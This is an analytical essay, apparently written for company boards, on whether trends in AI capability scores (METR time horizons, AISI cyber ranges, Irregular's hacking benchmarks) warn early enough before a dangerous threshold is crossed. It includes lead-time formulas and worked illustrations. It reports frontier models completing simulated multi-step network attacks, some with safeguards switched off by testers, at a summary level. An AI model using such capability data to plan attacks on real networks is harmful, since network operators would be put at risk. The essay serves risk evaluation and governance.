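An average can also hide opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2025) sorted questions by difficulty in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and then improved steadily. At first the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply once both groups were improving. Separate scores for easy and hard questions would have shown these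 changes.

### When a dangerous task hangs on one missing skill

A broad score averages many skills, but an attack may need every one of them. The 32-step attack, for example, failed because of one unreliable step. If a model improves at such a step, full success can jump while the average barely moves. Scoring each skill separately shows which one is missing, but if the model learns that skill abruptly, the separate score will also stay at zero until it does.

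The premise of gradual change fails in this case, which requires, among other conditions, that there be no way around the missing skill. A badly defended network may have many weaknesses, so an attacker who can't exploit one can try another. If any of five techniques would work, and a model has a 20 percent chance of having learned each one independently, it has a 67 percent chance of knowing at least one. Models will therefore tend to become able to break into some network before they learn any given technique, and the share of networks they can break into may rise fairly gradually. A jump is more likely when a target is well defended and has only one way in.

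The attacker must also be unable to supply the skill. If attackers can supply it, the model becomes useful to them before it can complete the attack alone, and a company that sets its capability threshold at full success without human help would notice the jump too late.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast when a skill will appear by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. In their model, with the value of α they measured, a skill that is useful half as often appears in a model about 1.9 times as large. Such a forecast would give a board some notice of a skill on which models still scored zero. But somebody would have to name the missing skill and estimate its frequency, and the forecast assumes that skills are independent and that models learn them strictly in order of usefulness.

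The director of the invented company can make a cruder check with existing results by having the testing team sort the latest model's failures by cause. If the test has 100 tasks, the model failed 52 of them. If those failures have dozens of unrelated causes, each new skill will add about a point, and the gradual trend is fairly likely to continue. If 40 of them share one cause, a single new skill could raise the score from 48 to 88 percent in one release, past the 80 percent threshold.

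## How frontier trends behaved in 2025 and 2026

Most of the experiments so far compared models of different sizes. A board instead gets scores from staff for models released at different times, such as May and November, and those models can differ in more than size. The results of 2025 and 2026 therefore test the early-warning argument as a director would encounter it, although under less carefully controlled conditions than the small experiments.

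### Why steady progress arrives in steps

Suppose the length of the hacking tasks that a company's best internal model can do doubles every four months, and the company releases a model every six months. Someone who tests only released models would see no change for six months and then a 2.8-fold increase (one and a half doublings) at once, even though progress inside the company was steady. A director can get a smoother trend by asking for results on unreleased models.

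Models also improve without a new release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which finished the 32-step attack The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the version AISI tested first. Ten attempts is a small sample, and if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by that much nearly one time in five by chance. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second cyber range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before, so at least part of the gain is probably real.

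Test results also depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter hacking tasks, to keep results comparable over time. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. On its ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably still improve with more, especially for recent models. A company that raises the token limit for each new model will therefore draw too steep a trend. If it keeps the old limit, it will underestimate what a well-funded attacker could get from the model.

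Training after pretraining can speed up progress in some abilities but not others. The research organisation Epoch AI found faster progress on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on these areas, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on another test, which gives models no external tools, though it had little earlier data to compare with. A program can often check whether a hacking attack worked, too. Advice on laboratory work is harder to check, so a board shouldn't assume that fast progress in one dangerous ability means fast progress in another.

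### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known attempt to measure AI progress against the calendar is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR's current method, set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and uses an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times.
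2. The model attempts each task several times. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
3. Analysts fit a curve that links the model's chance of success to the human time for the task.
4. They find the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. That length is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

In an analysis of the method, METR (2026) gives the curve as

success = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

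where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80 percent horizon follows from the same curve:

80 percent horizon = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

When β is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, which is roughly the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When β is 0.6, the ratio falls to a tenth.

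A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do. A model with this horizon also doesn't have an even chance of solving every two-hour task, because success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

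METR scores every attempt as all or nothing, but the time horizon can still grow gradually, partly because the set has about 230 tasks that range from seconds to more than 20 hours long. One newly learned skill therefore moves the curve only a little, unless it was the only skill missing for many of the long tasks.

### Software horizons since March 2025

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They also report that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025, horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year, or grown somewhat under fourfold a year.

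The shape of any such trend depends partly on which increases in task length are treated as equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

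The flat stretch could have made progress look too fast while models were passing through it, but it can't explain the speed since March 2025, because the best models were already past 30 minutes by then. The acceleration on tasks like METR's therefore looks like a real change in the trend rather than an effect of the units.

The human completion times are another possible source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the estimated times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For example, an error that makes every task look twice as long would double every horizon without changing the doubling time. The analyst could not test whether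 METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

It is much less certain how far the trend carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that models did worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR-style horizons, based on a general capability index, with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If a capability threshold concerns real networks, a trend based on tidy tasks may predict that models will cross it sooner than they do. Early warnings are safer than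 late ones, but a board that sees several may start to ignore them.

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, observed that AI progress had brought no very large jumps. This is consistent with a score that combines many separate skills, and it made progress easier to extrapolate. The first months of 2026 fit his observation somewhat less well.

### A forecast revised after seven weeks

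On 14 January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra published a prediction for the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours, and extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for a recent speed-up and predicted a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. This is close to the kind of forecast the extrapolation premise requires, a projection with a margin stated in advance.

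Five weeks later METR published a result for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The corrected estimate was about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative. With ten months still to go, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that models would struggle with half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the estimate would be more than 100 hours by then.

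The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or about thirteen months of progress at METR's latest rate. If Opus 4.6 had followed a 3.6-month doubling time from Opus 4.5, its horizon would have been about 8 hours. On the older, slower trend, it would have been between 6 and 7 hours. Both figures lie inside the interval, so the result that contradicted the forecast was too imprecise to establish whether there had been a jump.

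METR's own checks show how much the estimate depended on choices that could reasonably have gone another way.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Use only the tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

A better record on short tasks lowers the horizon because it makes the fitted curve steeper. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the standard curve can account for those failures only by sloping more gently, so it reaches 50 percent at a longer task length.

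The difference between public and private tasks came almost entirely from a few machine-learning optimisation problems, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the difference arose because the set has few long tasks, so a handful can have a large effect on the result.

There was still good evidence of progress that did not depend on the curve. Cotra pointed out that the set had 19 software tasks estimated to take a human more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

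Kinniment and colleagues report 27 hours by late November, much closer to Cotra's January median than to the March guess. The comparison is loose because METR measured the 27 hours on new tasks, but the January forecast seems to have been more accurate than Cotra expected. Cotra may have given too much weight in March to one release with a very wide interval. A board could easily make the same mistake, since a surprising new result gets more attention than the trend before it.

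### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR has also examined whether AI progress is speeding up inside Anthropic, which gave it access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main public measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

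According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's broader estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so that other developers wouldn't see confidential information. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and METR is quite uncertain about how to interpret some of what it saw.

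The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) suggested in *dprkay's Shortform* that the public graph instead shows one large jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump with no change of slope, but dprkay found that a jump with a moderately steeper slope fits the data quite well. Anyone extrapolating would choose between 1.63 and 1.9 times the earlier rate, a small difference compared with METR's own range.

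The cause of the acceleration matters more, because it affects whether the trend will go on bending. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out roughly how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace:

1. Progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better methods. If better methods alone doubled the pace, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
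2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that number, or about four to nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure again, to perhaps ten times.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calls the result very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. If something like this is happening, better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, and doubling times will keep getting shorter. An analyst who projects today's doubling time would then expect models to cross a capability threshold later than they actually would. Extrapolation could therefore fail even if capabilities improved gradually.

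### Three estimates of the cyber trend

AISI applies the time-horizon method to hacking, using an 80 percent success threshold. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, under the token limit, would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' time horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counted from late 2024, when models that reason before answering appeared. An 8-month doubling time gives 2.8-fold growth in a year, and a 4.7-month one gives 5.9-fold. If the February estimate is right, models had already been improving at the faster rate for about a year when AISI gave the 8-month figure. Even when horizons grow smoothly, analysts' estimates can be far out of date, because it takes several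 releases to see that the slope has changed.

The February estimate looked sturdy because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both the old trend and the new one. The range measures how much the fit depends on any one past model, not how far the next model may land from the trend. AISI did not present it as a margin for forecasts, and a director who had read it that way would have been surprised by the next release.

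AISI considers it unclear whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster one. They came from different companies, so a lucky training run at one of them doesn't explain both results well. But two results close together can show that models have risen above the earlier trend without showing how fast capabilities will grow from here.

METR's software results give some reason to prefer the faster trend. AISI used METR's data since late 2024 to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. METR's later figure is shorter still, at 3.6 months. Software progress seems to have sped up over several releases, and no single model dominates the estimate. It is harder to say whether hacking followed the same path, because the hacking tests ran out of long tasks just when they were needed.

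### Two simulated networks

On The Last Ones, the best model before Mythos Preview completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of 10 attempts. The step counts show a smaller jump than a headline about the first complete attack would suggest.

A rough calculation shows that the average number of steps completed and the completion rate are roughly consistent. If an attempt ends at the first failed step, and the model is equally likely to fail at each step it reaches, a model that averages 16 steps would finish about 22 percent of its attempts, and one that averages 22 would finish about 46 percent. Both actual completion rates were lower, perhaps because the later steps are harder. But the predicted rise of 24 percentage points is close to the observed rise of 30, and chance could easily account for the difference in samples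 of ten attempts.

So the jump in full completions looks mostly like the metric effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described. Mythos Preview was still a considerable advance, because its six extra steps make up almost a fifth of the attack. A board tracking the step count would have had some warning of the first full completion.

Zero Energy, AISI's better-defended range, is a harder case. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. An unrelated infrastructure problem had stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes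 All 12 Tests* (2026).

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. These conditions limit what a company can learn from the test about attacks on its own network. They affect the gap between Sol and its successors much less, as long as all the models had the same advantages.

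Luck doesn't explain the gap either. If Sol also had a dozen runs, its true success rate could plausibly have been as high as 22 percent, and GPT-6 Astra's as low as 76 percent, which would still be a very large change in one generation. Even at those rates, if success requires a chain of independent steps, the error rate per step must have fallen more than threefold, and more than fivefold if there are ten or more steps. So although exact scoring can exaggerate a gain, the underlying improvement here must have been large.

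Sol may have lacked a skill that the whole attack depended on. AISI noted that the Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. This could reflect a new skill or a large general improvement. The jump in pass rate from zero to 100 percent is consistent with both explanations, but the stage at which each of Sol's attempts stopped might distinguish them.

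The result surprised the people who built the range. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." They had already seen The Last Ones solved in April and had designed the new range to be harder. Their surprise suggests that when a score is still zero, experts cannot easily judge how soon it will rise.

### The same two models on broader tests

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* lets readers check how much of the Zero Energy result depended on that one network. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on three sets of hacking tests. FrontierCyber uses real, current software and hardware with no planted weakness, CyScenarioBench consists of long, multi-stage operations, and the Atomic Challenges are narrower exercises.

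| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

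GPT-6 Astra was clearly much better at hacking than Sol, but most of these scores rose without jumping from 0 to 100 percent. The odds of success grew about 3.5-fold on FrontierCyber as a whole and about 3.9-fold on CyScenarioBench. Even if Sol had started with a 22 percent chance of success on Zero Energy, a fourfold rise in the odds would have taken it only to 53 percent. Performance on that network therefore rose more sharply than hacking ability in general, as one would expect if a broad test averages over many skills and a single network depends on a few.

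General ability improved even less. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI's index puts Sol at 162, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-6 Astra at 166. A board that followed only a general index would have seen an ordinary improvement and missed the result on Zero Energy.

Sol's results partly support the premise of gradual change. Sol solved 34 FrontierCyber challenges and more than a quarter of the long scenarios on average, so a model with partial ability existed before one that could break into Zero Energy every time. A company running several tests would have known this. But nobody could have predicted from Sol's scores alone that the next model would break into that network in every run.

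Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the grades were of limited help in forecasting which ones a model would solve next. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so its results by grade could not have shown which challenges it would solve next. The grades fitted GPT-6 Astra only a little more closely, since it did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

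Evasion scores hardly changed between the two models. Neither model scored near the top or bottom of the scale, so a ceiling or floor in the test can't explain this. The improvements between the models probably did little for this skill. A single hacking score would have hidden that, and a board needs to know it if a capability threshold depends on attacks that go unnoticed.

### When tests run out of hard tasks

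Both models scored zero on the elite challenges, so that result, unlike the unchanged evasion score, can't show whether GPT-6 Astra came any closer than Sol to solving them. The network attack simulation is saturated at the other end of the scale.

In the spring of 2026 this problem affected the tests analysts used to draw trends. METR added an early result for Mythos Preview in May and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. AISI's set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

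If a model solves every long task, the results show that its horizon is long but set no upper limit on it. That is why the upper ends of AISI's error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are so high. Both models were above the earlier trends, but these tasks cannot show how far above, because either a modest acceleration or a very large jump could have produced a nearly perfect score.

New tasks make it possible to tell models apart again, but their scores can't be compared directly with scores on the old ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on a hacking test called ExploitBench and 39 percent on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, according to OpenAI figures reported in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The rebuilt version may be harder. The model's training data may also have included some of the older flaws, in which case the 100 percent partly reflects memory. Either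 way, an analyst can't plot the two scores as one trend and has to run earlier models on the new version to recover one.

A saturated test can sometimes still be useful if the testers record more than passes and failures. GPT-6 Astra already had the highest possible success rate on Zero Energy, so GPT-6.2 Astra could not improve on it, but Constantin reports that the median time for a successful run fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 and the median cost from $429 to $168. The time limit also affects how sudden the earlier change looks. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, Sol would still have scored zero, GPT-6 Astra would have finished fewer than half of its runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have finished at least half.

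## How many months of warning a trend gives

If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles at a steady rate, a director can estimate how long the company has between an alert and a dangerous level of success. The timing premise holds only if the company can notice and respond within that time. The calculations here are illustrations that combine real doubling times with invented thresholds, test dates and response times.

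### From a doubling time to a lead time

The simplest rule for the calculation comes from Ord's half-life model of 2025, in which an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a human would need for the task. The agent's chance of success is then

S = e^(−λt)

where t is the human time for the task and λ is the agent's failure rate per minute. Ord pointed out that if λ halves, the time horizon doubles at every success rate, whether 50, 80 or 99 percent. So if horizons double every T months, λ halves every T months. The number of months m that success on one fixed task takes to rise from S₁ to S₂ follows in three steps:

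1. At the start, ln S₁ = −λt.
2. After m months λ has fallen by a factor of 2^(m/T), so ln S₂ = −λt / 2^(m/T).
3. Dividing the first equation by the second removes both λ and t, and leaves ln S₁ / ln S₂ = 2^(m/T).

Taking logarithms gives the lead time:

m = T × log₂(ln S₁ / ln S₂)

The length of the warning does not depend on the length of the task. Models reach 10 percent on a task twice as long T months later, but then take just as long to get from 10 to 50 percent.

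Suppose a company sets its alert threshold at 10 percent success on a hacking task and its capability threshold at 50 percent. The ratio of the logarithms of these two success rates is 3.32, so the rise from 10 to 50 percent takes 1.73 doubling times. The table uses AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for hacking, 8 and 4.7 months, and METR's latest figure for software, 3.6 months. Suppose also that the company tests every three months and needs four months to put stronger safeguards in place.

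| Doubling time | From 10% to 50% | Left after a 3-month test interval | Left after a 4-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 13.9 months | 10.9 months | 6.9 months |
| 4.7 months | 8.1 months | 5.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 3.6 months | 6.2 months | 3.2 months | 0.8 months too late |

The safeguards are ready half a year before the model crosses the capability threshold with the slowest doubling time, but about three weeks after it with the fastest, even though the ability grew smoothly and the trend forecast was exactly right.

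Subtracting the whole test interval assumes the worst case, in which the score passes 10 percent just after a test. On average the delay would be half as long, which leaves 0.7 months of warning at the fastest pace. In the worst case, the next test would show 27 percent instead of 10, and a board could easily mistake an ordinary delay for a jump in capability.

The company could also set the alert lower. To leave seven months before a model reaches 50 percent, the alert has to go off at 28 percent success if the doubling time is 8 months, at 14 percent if it is 4.7, and at 7 percent if it is 3.6. A slower response makes this much harder. If the safeguards took a year and the doubling time was 3.6 months, the alert would have to go off at about four successes in a million attempts.

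Setting the capability threshold at a higher success rate means models reach it later. Going from 50 to 90 percent adds another 2.7 doubling times, or nearly ten months at the fastest pace. Ord calculated that with the seven-month doubling time METR first reported, the 99 percent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon did. A board can count this extra time as warning only if the danger requires a reliable model, and an attacker who can try again doesn't need one.

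The invented company's scores of 10, 22, 35 and 48 percent, taken six months apart, fit the formula fairly well with a doubling time of about 11 months. At that rate, the score would reach 80 percent in 19 months, compared with 15 months on the director's straight line and 12 months if the odds of success double with each release. But the formula describes only a single task, and the company's score is an average over a set of tasks.

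### When the failure rate is not constant

Ord proposed the constant failure rate partly because it was the simplest rule that roughly fitted METR's data, and he called for a formal comparison with other curves. He also listed reasons METR's tasks might not represent real work. A computer could score all of them, and they involved no other agents and had loose limits on resources. An attack on a defended network differs in at least some of these respects.

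METR's original data already pointed to a problem with the shape of the curve. A constant failure rate implies that the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) put it at a quarter to a sixth. The same data support another assumption behind the formula, that horizons at different success rates lengthen at the same pace. The 50 percent horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80 percent horizon every 204.

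Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, called a Weibull curve, to METR's data:

S = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s is a length of task that grows as models improve, and κ determines how the failure rate seems to change as tasks get longer. A κ of 1 gives a constant rate, and a lower κ gives a falling one. For leading models κ was between 0.6 and 0.9, and it showed no clear tendency to change as models improved, so it is reasonable to hold it fixed. If s doubles every T months, the lead time is the constant-rate lead time divided by κ. With κ at 0.6, going from 10 to 50 percent success takes 2.9 doubling times instead of 1.73.

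METR's own curve gives an even longer lead time. When β, which sets the curve's steepness, is 1, the same rise takes 3.2 doubling times. Hamilton compared the two curves on 14 models, and each curve fitted seven better. At the fastest pace, both curves would give the company in the example more than ten months between its two thresholds, compared with about six under the constant rate.

A board shouldn't rely on the extra months, because these curves average over many tasks of the same length. The average can rise slowly even while models go quickly from almost never solving each task to almost always solving it. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a mean pass rate does not show how success varies across tasks. A model that scores 10 percent on a hundred tasks may solve each one a tenth of the time, or may solve ten every time and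 the other ninety never. If the task the board worries about is among the ninety, the board learns little from the 10 percent score.

In METR's data, models' successes seem to come more from tasks they solve reliably than from tasks they solve occasionally. Nguyen and Fithian, who recomputed METR's time horizons, also looked at sets of repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. In 83 percent of these sets, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if success depended only on the model and the task's length.

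Zhao used this kind of agreement between runs to estimate how steeply success falls with length on an individual task. The method compares the chance that one run succeeds with the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. If a model always solves half the tasks of a given length and never solves the other half, both chances are 50 percent. If it solves every task half the time, the chance of two successes is 25 percent. The closer the two chances are, the more abruptly a model must go from failing an individual task to solving it.

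The result is k, the single-task equivalent of κ. For the leading models in METR's newer data set, the median of 1/k was about 0.52. If improving the model has the same effect on success as shortening the task, success on a single task would rise from 10 to 50 percent in 0.9 doubling times.

| Assumption | Doubling times from 10% to 50% | T = 8 | T = 4.7 | T = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tasks, METR's curve with β = 1 | 3.2 | 25.4 months | 14.9 months | 11.4 months |
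| Average over tasks, Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 | 2.9 | 23.1 months | 13.6 months | 10.4 months |
| Constant failure rate | 1.7 | 13.9 months | 8.1 months | 6.2 months |
| Single task, 1/k = 0.52 | 0.9 | 7.2 months | 4.2 months | 3.2 months |

The single-task row is the least certain. Zhao's method assumes that the spread of task difficulty is the same at every length. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, the median of 1/k across all the models in the newer data rose from 0.66 to 0.78. On those tasks, no leading model's result ruled out a constant failure rate. With a median of 0.78, the lead time at the fastest pace would be 4.9 months. Still, the shorter warning on a single task matters for a board whose capability threshold is success against one kind of target. The average score on a broad test may rise for a year while success on that target passes through the useful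 warning range in a few months.

AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks offer a rough comparison with a real trend. The success rate on them took between one and two years to rise from just over 10 percent to 50 percent. With the 8-month doubling time that AISI estimated in 2025, the constant rate predicts 14 months for this rise, and the two averaged curves predict about two years. The dates are too imprecise to show which prediction is closer.

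### When the doubling time is wrong

Every lead time in the table is proportional to T, so an error in T produces the same percentage error in the lead time. When AISI revised its estimate of T from 8 months to 4.7, the warning in the first illustration fell from 13.9 months to 8.1. A company that had planned around the older figure would have had about one month to spare instead of the almost seven it expected.

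The statistical interval around a fitted doubling time understates the uncertainty in the lead time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's data, gives a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a 95 percent interval from 3.7 to 5.1, which puts the illustrative lead time between 6.4 and 8.8 months. That interval assumes exponential growth, but the four growth curves fitted in the reanalysis matched the past about equally well and gave very different forecasts. The reanalysis also treats the human times as exactly known, which makes its intervals too narrow.

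Releases also turn the smooth rise into steps. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a release every six months, a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time would be followed by one that succeeds 48 percent of the time. The board would see one score at the alert threshold and the next almost at the capability threshold. With an 8-month doubling time, the successor would reach only 25 percent.

Chance can delay the warning further if the test is small. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent has a 35 percent chance of failing all of its first ten attempts. A company that tests once a quarter would then get no warning until its next test three months later, and at the fastest pace those three months are about half of the lead time.

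### If the skill arrives in a jump

The calculation is different for an ability that a model either has or lacks. Suppose an attack depends on one such skill, and a model without it always scores zero. Four releases, six months apart, have independent chances of 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent of learning the skill. These numbers are invented, but in the experiments with repeated random seeds, the chance of learning a skill rose gradually like this in some small models.

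| Release | Chance that this model has the skill | Chance that the skill first appears here | Scores before it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | None |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 38% | 0, 0 |
| 4 | 90% | 23% | 0, 0, 0 |

The third column is the chance that the release has the skill, multiplied by the chance that every earlier one lacked it. For the third release that is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 38 percent. There is a 2.5 percent chance that none of the four has the skill.

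When every earlier model has scored zero, the trend gives no warning, whichever release first has the skill. A line fitted to those scores predicts another zero, and testing the same models more often would only add more zeros.

The zeros can even mislead. Suppose the board initially thinks it equally likely that these chances are right or that no model in the series can learn the skill. Three zeros in a row had a one-in-four probability if the chances were right and were certain otherwise, so after seeing them the board should put the probability that the chances are right at only 20 percent. It would then estimate an 18 percent chance that the fourth model has the skill. If the rising chances were right, the true figure would be 90 percent.

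If the board knew the chances, it could, for example, require safeguards before any release with more than a 20 percent chance of having the skill. The safeguards would then be ready for the second release, and the company would be unprepared only if the first release had the skill, a 10 percent risk. If the board instead waited until the chance exceeded 50 percent, the safeguards would not be ready until the third release, and the risk of being unprepared would rise to 37 percent.

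If the company prepares early by putting safeguards in place from the second release, there is a 63 percent chance that neither of the first two releases will need them. In that case, the company will have paid for at least six months of protection before it was necessary.

The company would have to train small models repeatedly to estimate the chances that a model learns the skill, because it could not work them out from the headline scores of released models.

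### Partial credit

When a task has stages, testers can often see progress before the model completes the whole task. In the earlier example of a 32-step attack, a model that gets 84 percent of steps right finishes only 0.4 percent of its attempts. If a board counts from that point, the formula gives three doubling times of notice before the model reaches 50 percent full success. That is 24 months with an 8-month doubling time and about 11 months with a 3.6-month one, compared with 14 and 6 months if the board counts from 10 percent full success.

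Partial credit can also reduce the number of attempts needed to measure a very low success rate. Suppose an attack has five stages, and a model that reaches a stage completes it 20 percent of the time. The model will complete the whole attack about once in 3,125 attempts. Testers can instead start the model at the beginning of each stage, give it 50 attempts at each, and multiply the five success rates. This takes only 250 short attempts, and the estimate will usually be within a factor of three or four of the true rate.

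Statisticians have estimated the chances of other rare events this way since the 1950s. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Phuong and colleagues applied the idea to tests of dangerous capabilities in 2024, with a method that bounds the chance of a model completing a whole task. They also measured how much information an expert had to supply for the model to complete the task, which is useful if the likely attacker has some expertise.

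The method can overestimate or underestimate the danger. The multiplication assumes that the model must pass every stage in order, so it can underestimate the danger from a model that skips a stage or finds another way in. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* also warns that the situation testers prepare for each stage may differ from the one a model would reach on its own, that a shared cause may make several attempts fail together, and that an agent may improve from one attempt to the next.

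Zhao's experiments with chains of calculations show that a prepared starting point can greatly improve a model's results. When a small open model had to do all 48 steps at once, well under half of its runs were fully correct. When it started at step 25 with the correct intermediate result, its failure rate on each group of six steps was only 1.4 to 4.6 percent. At those rates it would complete the second half between 83 and 95 percent of the time.

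Starting afresh shortened the lists in the prompt and removed the model's earlier reasoning, and the experiment could not separate the effects of these two changes. Although a network attack is very different from a chain of sums, a company that tested each half from a clean start would have greatly overestimated this model's reliability.

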